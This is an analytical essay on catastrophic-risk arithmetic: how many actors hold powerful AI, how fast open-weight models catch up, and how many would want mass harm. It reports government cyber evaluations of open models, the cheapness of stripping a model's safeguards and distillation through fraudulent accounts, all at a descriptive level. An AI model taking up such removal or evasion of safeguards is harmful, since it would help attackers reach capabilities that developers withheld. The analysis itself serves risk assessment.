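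If the test had ended in human extinction, nobody would be around to notice. This is a serious problem for estimates of extinction risk, but much less of one for estimates of a catastrophe that kills 15 per cent of people, because the survivors could record it.

### One dangerous holder among many

Sotos shows that the formula also works when holders have different probabilities, as long as nobody's p is above about 10 per cent. A holder whose p is three times as high as the others' counts as three holders, which makes N larger.

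He argues from this that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would add little to the danger. If its p were the same as a biologist's, adding it to 3,000 human holders would shorten the median survival time by 28 days, and adding it to 30,000 would shorten it by less than seven hours. A much more dangerous machine, with a p of 5 per cent a year, would add as much risk as 50,000 ordinary holders. He still thinks it would matter less than biotechnology, because he expects there to be 50,000 capable humans before there is such a machine.

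That conclusion depends on his high estimates of N. In his own example with 3,000 biologists, the murderous machine would be about 17 times as dangerous as all the humans combined, and it would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. Similarly, in his example with 2,755 billionaires, if just one had a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the median would fall from 251 years to 4.2.

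The risk from each class of holders depends on N multiplied by p. Sotos also claims that the most numerous class dominates the total risk, which would be true if every class were about equally dangerous but need not be otherwise. He counts two people who could each set off a global nuclear catastrophe. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, together they would add as much risk as 20,000 of his biologists.

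### When catastrophe is not inevitable

A continuing risk must eventually end in disaster if its probability per unit time stays fixed, though many people assume this of any continuing risk. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper about the search for aliens, states that "even for a fixed extinction probability per unit time, extinction is inevitable". But it also argues that the threats to a species shrink as it spreads to other stars, because a disaster at one star leaves the rest unharmed.

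If holders are independent, whether the world has any chance of escaping catastrophe for ever depends on the sum of their individual probabilities of causing one, taken over every holder in every future year. The world has some chance if this sum is finite and no holder is 100 per cent certain to cause a catastrophe, but no chance if the sum is infinite.

The proof starts from the fact that 1 − p is never more than e^(−p). The chance of survival is therefore at most e^(−total), which shrinks to zero as the total grows without limit. If the total is finite, there is a date after which the remaining probabilities add up to less than a half. By Boole's inequality, the chance of a catastrophe after that date is also less than a half. Before that date there are only finitely many risks, and the world has some chance of surviving each one, so its chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero.

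*Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (Nye, 2022) quotes an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year, and each year people cut it to 80 per cent of the previous year's level. The yearly chances of 1 per cent, 0.8 per cent, 0.64 per cent and so on add up to 5 per cent, so the risk for all time is about 5 per cent. Nye, a Harvard political scientist, thought people could live moral lives with that probability. He contrasted it with the 1960 claim by the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty. For a war to be even 99 per cent likely within ten years, the yearly chance would have to be about 37 per cent.

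However, the risk has to keep falling by the same percentage each year. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, proved that a constant yearly reduction keeps the eventual probability of war below one, whatever the starting point. They also found that if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, war eventually becomes certain. Suppose people cut Garwin's 1 per cent by 20 per cent in the first year, 16 per cent in the second, 12.8 per cent in the third and so on. The risk would level off at about 0.35 per cent a year, which makes war more likely than not within a couple of centuries.

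A yearly risk that falls towards zero can still add up to an infinite total. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent in the first year, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain eventually. But the median survival time is around 10^30 years, vastly longer than the age of the universe, so the practical question is how large the total gets over a few decades or centuries.

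The condition applies to growing numbers of holders as well as to passing years. Suppose p is inversely proportional to N, so that p = c/N for some constant c, perhaps because defence or deterrence improves as the number of holders grows. The expected number of catastrophes per year then stays at c, and the yearly risk of at least one levels off at 1 − e^(−c) as N grows. If c is 0.01, the risk is about 1 per cent a year whether there are a thousand holders or a billion.

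If p falls more slowly than that, such as in inverse proportion to the square root of N, a hundredfold rise in holders means ten times as many expected catastrophes, and the risk climbs towards certainty as N grows. If p falls faster than N rises, adding holders reduces the total risk. To stop the yearly risk from growing, defences must therefore at least halve p each time the number of holders doubles. Even a steady risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, so long-term survival is likely only if c falls as well.

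### Differences between holders and doubt about all of them

The formula assumes that every holder has the same p and that p is known. Both assumptions are false, and it matters a great deal which one is relaxed.

If two holders each have a p of 10 per cent, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If one has a p of zero and the other 20 per cent, the average p is still 10 per cent, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 80 per cent. In a third case, both holders have the same p, but nobody knows whether it is zero or 20 per cent, and the two values are equally likely. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 100 per cent if p is zero and 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, if p is 20 per cent, which averages to 82 per cent.

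These answers are almost the same because there are only two holders. With a million holders, the answers can differ greatly, even when the average p is one in a million in each case. If every holder is at exactly one in a million, the risk in a year is 63 per cent. If 1 per cent of the holders are at one in 10,000 and the rest are at zero, it is still 63 per cent. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that *all* the holders are at one in 10,000, and a 99 per cent chance that all of them are at zero, the risk is about 1 per cent, because a catastrophe is practically certain in the first case and impossible in the second.

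If all the holders share the same uncertain p, the expected chance of survival is higher than it would be if p were known to equal its average. This follows from Jensen's inequality. A graph of the chance of survival, (1 − p)^N, against p falls steeply at first and then flattens out, and on any curve that bends this way, the average of the values at several points is higher than the value at the average point. Once a catastrophe is practically certain, raising p further barely lowers the chance of survival, so high values of p reduce the expected chance by less than low values raise it.

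Sotos remarks that spread in p always worsens the odds, but this is true only of differences between holders whose individual values are known, as in the example with one holder at zero and the other at 20 per cent. For a fixed average, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so any difference between holders lowers the chance that all of them behave. The loss is tiny unless someone's p is large, which is why his method of counting a dangerous holder as several ordinary ones works so well. When the spread represents doubt about a value that all the holders share, more spread around a fixed average improves the odds, and can do so enormously when there are many holders.

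A well-known treatment of the Fermi paradox relies on a similar effect. Astronomers estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as how often life begins on a suitable planet. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced the single best guess for each factor with a range of possible values. According to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), multiplying the best guesses gives a chance of less than one in 10^33 that humans are alone in the galaxy, while using the ranges gives one in three. The average number of civilisations per galaxy can be high even when there is a good chance of none, if the average comes from a few possibilities in which life is very common.

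The value of p depends partly on a person's temper, skill and grievances, but much of it depends on conditions that are the same for everyone, including whether a sufficiently powerful weapon is possible, how hard it is to make, and how well vaccines or other defences would work. Sotos calls it "reasonable to hypothesize" that some genetic sequence codes for a microbe that would end civilisation, and says that nobody can rule it out. His median of 3.8 years assumes that such a microbe is within reach. If there is, say, a 50 per cent chance that no such microbe is within anyone's reach, the chance of surviving this danger never drops below 50 per cent, however many biologists there are and however long they work.

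Doubt about p is still not reassuring in itself, because Jensen's inequality compares cases with the same average. People who make a reassuring estimate usually give the most likely value, which can be far below the average. Suppose there are a million holders and the most likely value of p is one in a billion, which would make the yearly risk 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that p is actually one in 100,000, the yearly risk is about 10 per cent, almost all of it from that possibility.

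### Doubt spread over a range

In the example with a million holders, p had only two possible values. A more realistic picture spreads the doubt over every value between 0 and 1, and a convenient way to do so is the beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). For a given average, a smaller a means more doubt about p. If T is the number of holder-years, the expected chance of survival is a ratio of gamma functions (the extension of factorials to fractions):

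Γ(a + b) Γ(b + T) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + T)]

When b is large, the probability of survival is close to (1 + T/b)^(−a). For large T it shrinks in proportion to T^(−a), so over any fixed period it falls as a power of N. If p is known, it falls much faster, exponentially. The table compares the risks when the average p is one in a million in every column.

| Holder-years | Risk if p is known | Risk if a = 1 | Risk if a = 0.1 |
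|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 50% | 21% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 91% | 37% |
| 100 million | Practically 100% | 99% | 50% |

When a is 0.1 and the number of holders is already large, multiplying it by ten removes only about a fifth of the remaining chance of survival. The risk still approaches certainty as the number grows, as the many-holders argument claims, because a beta distribution assigns no probability to p being exactly zero. However, the risk reaches only 50% after a hundred million holder-years.

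A year without a catastrophe also changes the estimate. Under the beta distribution, T holder-years without a catastrophe add T to b, which lowers the average p to a/(a + b + T). If a is 0.1 and the average starts at one in a million, it falls to about one in 11 million after a million such holder-years. The average falls because the record makes high values of p less plausible, even though no holder has become safer.

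Estimating the risk from past holders works only if future holders resemble them. Millions of holder-years without a catastrophe among trained biologists would be much weaker evidence about newcomers who got their expertise from an AI system.

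## How many actors hold powerful AI

The number of actors in the calculation, N, depends on the capability in question and the kind of access it requires. In late 2026, between three and ten companies could train a model at or near the frontier, while well over a billion people used such models through a website or an app.

### Four nested groups

The actors that can train a frontier model are the smallest group. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 29 organisations that had trained a model with more computation than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. GPT-3 was four years old by then, so these organisations had passed the frontier of 2020 but not necessarily that of 2024.

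Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index of model ability. In May 2026 at least four companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) had a model that scored above 155. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had reached about 150, which was GPT-5's score in August 2025. Lowering the threshold from 155 to about 150, a difference of roughly half a year of progress, therefore raises the count from four to seven.

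A much larger group can run and modify a strong open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, all big open-weight models, came out within six weeks at the end of 2026. TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory, lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters and its smallest version at 626 gigabytes. That version fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cloud companies rent out by the hour. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, so it would need two or three such servers.

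Nobody knows how many organisations do this. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese models in American business. The investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that the models were already widely used but that much of the use was hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, and that neither it nor Airbnb had paid the developers anything. Because companies can use these models without paying, sales figures can't be used to count how many do.

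The committees requested documents and briefings from only three companies, so they learned more about how a firm adopts these models than about how many firms have adopted them. Running one of these models takes a few engineers and enough money to rent a server or two. Tens of thousands of organisations could surely do that, and the real number may be in the hundreds of thousands, but this is a guess.

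Downloading a model is easier still. At 100 megabits per second, the smallest version of Ergo takes about 14 hours to download, and it fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The world has around 1.5 billion fixed broadband lines, so hundreds of millions of people could download it.

The largest group of actors can use a model through a company's monitored service. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese researchers, Kyle Chan notes that several hundred dollars buys access to models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

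| Who | Rough number in late 2026 | Control over the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers able to train a frontier model | 3 to 10 | Complete |
| Organisations able to run and modify a strong open-weight model | Tens to hundreds of thousands (a guess) | Nearly complete, but they start from someone else's training |
| People able to download one | Hundreds of millions | The same in principle, but few have the hardware |
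| Users of monitored services | Over a billion | Little, and the company can refuse or cut them off |

### More holders and stronger leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how AI can spread to more actors while the leaders stay ahead. How much computation a given sum of money buys depends on the price of chips, and how much performance that computation yields depends on how good the algorithms are. Both amounts increase over time.

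This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that actors can get a better model for the same budget, so those with the biggest budgets reach levels nobody has reached before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described both effects for data instead of computation.

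Suppose a model can do some dangerous thing, X, once its performance passes a certain level. A large company reaches that level first. Later a medium-sized firm can afford to train a model that does X, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has models that do something else, Y, which nobody else's models can do.

GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that pace, a model like GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, would cost about $300,000 by 2028. Meanwhile, the leading developers are spending more. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. So the number of frontier developers can stay near ten while the number able to match older frontier models keeps growing.

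Only the access effect adds holders, because it makes Toner's fixed levels of capability cheaper to reach. The performance effect matters for premise 4, since the leaders could use their stronger models for defence. But their lead may not last in every field. Once better performance stops making a model more useful for some task, extra spending gains the leaders little and everyone else catches up.

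Some dangerous capabilities may also never need a large budget. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that training GPT-3 did. Far more actors may therefore be able to train a specialised scientific model than a frontier language model, and counting only the big laboratories would miss them.

### Ways around the cost of training

An actor can also get a powerful model without training one.

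A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately gives everyone a model they didn't have to pay to train. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can't undo such a release. The US House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

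A developer can leave some abilities out of a model it releases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. The model is very good at programming and presumably worse at hacking, although further training might restore some of that skill. Governments could also slow the spread of open models. According to the House chairmen, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That would not affect the weights already in circulation.

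Distillation lets a developer copy a stronger model without its weights. The developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The chairmen write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers doing this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

An actor can match the frontier in one capability and be well behind it in another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results for hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 achieved the most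 serious kind of exploit in none of 41 tasks, compared with about 20 for the leading models. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if American companies' services refuse most hacking requests, which leaves few such answers to copy.

Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal a model's weights. Theft by a state adds one holder if the state keeps the weights to itself, but a leak can add many. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and Bernardi and colleagues note that someone posted it publicly online within a week.

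Paid access reaches the most people but gives them the least control over the model. Some companies also let customers retrain a model, which gives those customers somewhat more control. The company can still watch for misuse in both cases, so the chance that any one user causes a catastrophe depends partly on the company. A billion users of one well-monitored service might therefore add less risk than a thousand groups who run their own copies.

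### How long before a capability is public

The lag between closed and open-weight models can be used to estimate roughly when a new capability will spread beyond a few companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the latest measurement, from October 2026, which covers hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

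Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models in general ability by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was six months when the open-weight model had to have a strictly higher score. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level overall with a closed model from the previous December, and level in hacking with one from February. AISI estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

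Other estimates of the lag are longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month gap for another leading Chinese model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to do well on tests they can see.

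Amazon's own results for Ergo show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Amazon (2026) reported a score of 74 for Ergo and 71 for Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic. On private tasks from Amazon's businesses, Ergo scored 65 and Opus 5.5 scored 85. Ergo beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from seven months earlier, which scored 55, and Mistral Large 4, which scored 39. Amazon had an incentive to make Ergo look good, so the 20-point gap it reported is fairly convincing.

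Nearly all these estimates put the lag at four to ten months. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview was one of two closed models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. In July AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps. By September, five months after Mythos Preview, an American AI developer was reporting that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

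At first such a model needs data-centre chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a home computer could run a model about as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

These lags run from the date a company released or announced its model. Companies finish models before announcing them and never release some, so the time between a capability's first appearance and its publication is longer than the measured lag. Toner calls the period before a capability becomes widely available the adaptation buffer, because society can use it to prepare. The difference in ability can also change while the lag in months stays the same. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than for earlier models, but added that "the months are denser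 now".

Publication can greatly increase the number of holder-years. Suppose five companies hold a capability for the six months before publication, and 20,000 organisations hold it for the six months after. The companies accumulate 2.5 holder-years and the organisations 10,000. Delaying publication by a month would avoid about 1,700 holder-years, provided that all 20,000 organisations are actually holders.

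### Does downloading a model make someone a holder?

For most people it doesn't, because computing power, skill and materials can each stand in the way.

Computing power is the weakest of the obstacles. Few people own a server that can run Ergo. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon had optimised the model for its own chips, so it was unclear how easy it would be to run elsewhere at first. But anyone with a credit card can rent a server, and these models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated corporate network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

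Skill is a bigger obstacle, but in hacking that obstacle is shrinking. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on that network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The testers had given the model a way in, and the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help. Many people who download the model and have a little technical knowledge may already have that capability, but breaking into a small company is very far from a catastrophe.

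In biology, an AI model supplies only part of what a project needs. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian argues that AI design tools are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, cross-border access to materials and the online spread of practical know-how that scientists normally learn by doing. Governments can still restrict equipment and materials after they can no longer restrict the model.

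Suppose a million people download a model. Say one in ten can run it properly, one in ten has the practical skill for some dangerous project, and one in a hundred can get the materials and a place to work. If these advantages were independent, only 100 people would have all three. They probably aren't, since a professional laboratory tends to have the computers, the skilled staff and the materials. If everyone with the materials also had the other two, there would be 10,000 holders, so N could differ by a factor of 100 for the same number of downloads.

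Some of those 10,000 could have completed the project without the model, so the download would not have made them holders. The model adds someone to N only if it provides the last thing they needed to complete the project. How often that happens depends on how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success, which varies with the attacker's starting skill.

Open-weight models may not yet have given anyone the ability to cause a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, since none of them came close to demonstrating that ability in tests.

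## How many holders would want to cause mass harm

Bostrom suggests that the apocalyptic residual may exceed one in a million people, but that is a share of the whole population. The many-holders argument depends on the residual's share of the people able to act, which could be much lower or much higher. For example, someone who wants to end the world but could never manage a laboratory project adds nothing to the risk from engineered disease, while a biologist with the same wish might add more than all her colleagues combined.

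The residual also leaves out some dangerous people. An attacker who releases something that spreads on its own, such as a contagious disease, doesn't control how many people it reaches. Someone who wants to kill a few hundred people could end up killing millions, so the count should also include holders with fairly limited aims.

### Amodei's argument about ability and motive

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the people able to cause mass death have mostly been the people least likely to want it. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, self-discipline and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner might carry out a school shooting but could not release a plague. People who have either the ability or the motive to cause mass death may therefore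 be less likely than average to have the other.

Amodei fears that AI will break this link. A model that guided an average person through weeks or months of technical work would give the loner the virologist's ability without the virologist's career or temperament. He thinks there may be many malicious people of average ability, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

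An example with invented numbers shows how much the correlation matters. Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million want to kill on a mass scale. At first 10,000 people have the skill to do it, and then AI raises that number to a million.

| Situation | Holders | Expected number of willing holders | Willing share of holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, ability and motive unrelated | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |
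| Before AI, willing people a tenth as likely as average to have the skill | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million |
| With AI, ability and motive unrelated | 1 million | 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| With AI, willing people ten times as likely as average to have the skill | 1 million | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

If the correlation was negative before AI and disappears as the number of holders grows by a factor of 100, the expected number of willing holders grows by a factor of 1,000. The growth in holders accounts for a factor of 100, and the end of the correlation accounts for the other factor of ten.

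The last row of the table is possible because people who want a weapon seek help with one, while most people with the same AI model never ask. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos considers the extreme case of somebody who learns the skill specifically to end civilisation. In his model, where no attack ever fails, one such person makes the end certain.

Amodei gives no measurements of the negative correlation between ability and the motive to cause mass harm. He acknowledges in a footnote that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against him. He answers that if an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, however rare the motive is among such people. That works for difficult attacks, but if educated people are also common among terrorists whose attacks took little skill, the correlation is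 probably weaker than he thinks, and AI has less of a correlation to break.

### Who has wanted to do it

The philosopher Émile Torres has sorted the people who might want to end the world into groups by motive. Apocalyptic believers expect something better to follow the destruction. Some radical environmentalists think the biosphere would be better off without humans. A few people might conclude on moral grounds that ending all life is the surest way to end suffering. Others simply hate humanity, as some school shooters have said in writing. The classification doesn't include a count of these people.

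Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, had an apocalyptic motive, money and scientists. One of the scientists, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. According to Amodei, Endo tried to make biological weapons but lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. (Amodei mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader. The leader was Shoko Asahara.)

Aum is a problem for the idea that motive and ability rarely occur together, because within a group a leader can supply the motive and recruits can supply the skill. The difficulty of the work protected the public from a biological attack by Aum. It was too hard even for a trained virologist with a wealthy organisation behind him.

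Al-Qaeda wanted to kill a great many people, but its aims were political, and it hoped to gain power in a world that survived its attacks. Amodei cites the hijackers of 11 September 2001 as evidence that ideological attackers will work long and patiently. Al-Qaeda also tried to develop biological weapons in Afghanistan before the American invasion, apparently without producing anything usable. A group like this counts as a dangerous holder if it would use a weapon whose effects it couldn't limit, but its political aims give it some reason not to.

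The size of the residual can change. Ćirković argues that totalitarian societies drive a significant fraction of their members to want destruction, some by teaching them contempt for life and others by brutalising them until they despise humanity. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković worries about a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to catch potential attackers, and the surveillance becomes oppressive and creates more attackers.

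Ćirković's main evidence is a novel. Some real cases fit his view. For example, some biographers believe that torture in Egyptian prisons made Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, more extreme. But Aum formed in democratic Japan, and Theodore Kaczynski grew up in the United States. If Ćirković is even partly right, though, watching every holder could increase the share who want to do harm, while making it harder for them to act.

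### Pilots and other people's lives

One way to estimate how often people misuse a power they already have is to look at airline pilots, each of whom can kill a few hundred people within minutes.

Between 1994 and 2023, pilots probably crashed six airliners on purpose, killing 680 people including themselves. Officials disagree about the cause in two of the six cases, and one investigation is still open. A rough guess of about 200,000 airline pilots on average in those years gives six million pilot-years, or about one deliberate crash per million pilot-years.

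Future holders of dangerous technology could be more or less likely than pilots to cause mass harm deliberately. Pilots have regular medical examinations and usually a colleague in the next seat, while a holder working at home has neither. On the other hand, most of the pilots who crashed deliberately seem to have wanted to die, and the passengers died because they were on board. Someone who wants to die has little reason to spend months making a biological weapon.

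Far more pilots have suicidal thoughts than ever act on them in the air. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of research prompted by the 2015 crash in which a co-pilot killed 150 people, cites a survey in which 4.1 per cent of airline pilots had thought about harming themselves or being better off dead in the past two weeks. Among 200,000 pilots, that would be about 8,200 at any time, whereas a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner once every five years. Counting people who are in despair, or who say online that they hate humanity, would therefore greatly overestimate the number of attackers.

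The rate also rises and falls. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* compared fatal accidents in American private flying before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the first year afterwards, a fatal accident was 3.7 times as likely to be a suicide as before. By the third year, the likelihood was close to its earlier level. The first-year figure rests on only four suicides. According to *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident*, suicides made up six of 1,292 fatal American accidents in the five years before the Germanwings crash and three of 454 in the two years after, which is too few to show whether the crash had an effect.

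Amodei describes a similar pattern among murderers. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common from the 1990s, although no new technology explains the change. He thinks killers copied one another. Copying can increase the number of attacks that follow the first of a new kind, though it can't make the first more likely. It would matter most for weapons like city bombs, because many of them would have to go off to cause a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale.

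### Attempts with AI so far

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-backed hackers, criminals, spyware companies and propaganda institutions. Most of them wanted money, secrets, influence or a military advantage. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one rocket and asked Claude within hours why the test had failed.

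Anthropic also published five biological cases, all involving working scientists whose research could have served either medicine or weapons. Several had disguised their identity or location to get access. Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, drew a firmer conclusion. Its *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) treats the report as clear proof that some people will attempt misuse. The Yemeni rocket case alone would prove that for misuse in general, but the biological cases don't identify anybody who wanted to cause mass death.

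They don't rule it out either. Anthropic points out that users who state a malicious purpose tend to be unsophisticated, while capable ones make their requests look like ordinary science. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Readers can't calculate a rate of dangerous intent from the report, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and did not say how many users it examined to find them.

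Terrorism provides better evidence of intent, because people have planned attacks or carried them out. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also describes interviews in which militants from the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Cambridge University researchers that they use chatbots "a lot", including to make their explosives more powerful. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. People who want to kill are clearly willing to use AI, but in these cases they used it for familiar kinds of attack.

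### Why mass-casualty attacks are rare

There has been only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. That could be because few people want to carry out such attacks, because few can, or because other weapons suit attackers better. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when AI makes attacks easier.

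| Why attacks are rare | What should happen as AI makes them easier |
|---|---|
| Few people want to | Attacks increase with the number of holders, but from a very low level |
| Few people can | Attacks rise steeply, as people who already want to carry them out become able to |
| Other weapons serve better | Bombings and cyberattacks increase, while biological attacks stay rare |

The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, sums up the case for the first explanation as "People Don't Do Things". Few people seriously try to cause mass harm, and most who do are bad at it. Otherwise the world would already look very different, even without AI. This is a good argument, since there are many easy ways to kill a dozen strangers and hardly anyone uses them. He doesn't find it very comforting, because a few attacks cause most of the damage. With so few competent attempts, a very large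 disaster might come without a smaller one first as a warning.

Aum is the best evidence for the second explanation, because it tried to make biological weapons and failed. Few bioterrorism incidents are known, even including hoaxes and threats, whereas one might expect many failures like Aum's if many others wanted to make such weapons and couldn't. But the lack of attempts doesn't show that few people want to, because people rarely attempt something they expect to fail at.

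The third explanation is that biological weapons are bad weapons as well as hard to make. Biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera this in interviews for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and can't vaccinate his own side without giving the plan away. For almost any real aim, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so it won't necessarily make biological weapons more attractive by comparison. The plots in which terrorists have used AI so far fit this explanation well.

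The argument is strongest for attackers who want something specific, such as territory, money or the death of a particular enemy. It is much weaker for the apocalyptic residual, because someone who wants civilisation to end may see uncontrolled spread as an advantage. Olvera also acknowledges that the calculation could change if new technology let attackers target people by ancestry or sex, or if economic upheaval left more people desperate.

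Amodei thinks a similar objection is the best one to his argument. A biological attack might kill the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and takes months of patience that most disturbed people lack. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. But he calls these obstacles "very flimsy protection", since motives can change for any reason and a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He sees a serious risk that, over several years, someone among millions of people will carry out an attack that kills millions.

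Each of the three explanations is probably true of some people. A lonely teenager may want to kill many people but lack the skill, a political group may have the skill but prefer bombs, and almost no biologists want to hurt anyone. AI would then have its largest effect on people who have the motive and would choose a biological weapon if they could make one, but nobody has counted how many such people there are.

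### How much a record without attacks can prove

The rule of three, a standard statistical result, gives an upper limit on the rate of attacks when none has happened. If p is now each holder's yearly chance of attacking, the chance of no attacks in T holder-years is e^(−pT), which is about 5 per cent when pT equals 3. So after T holder-years without an attack, p is below 3/T with 95 per cent confidence.

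If all 180,000 of Sotos's frequent authors on genetics counted as holders, they would have accumulated about 1.4 million holder-years between 2008 and 2015. None of them is known to have carried out a biological attack in those years, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on their attack rate is about two per million holder-years. A million holders attacking at that rate would carry out about two attacks a year. Extending the record to the end of 2026 lowers the limit only to about 0.9 per million holder-years.

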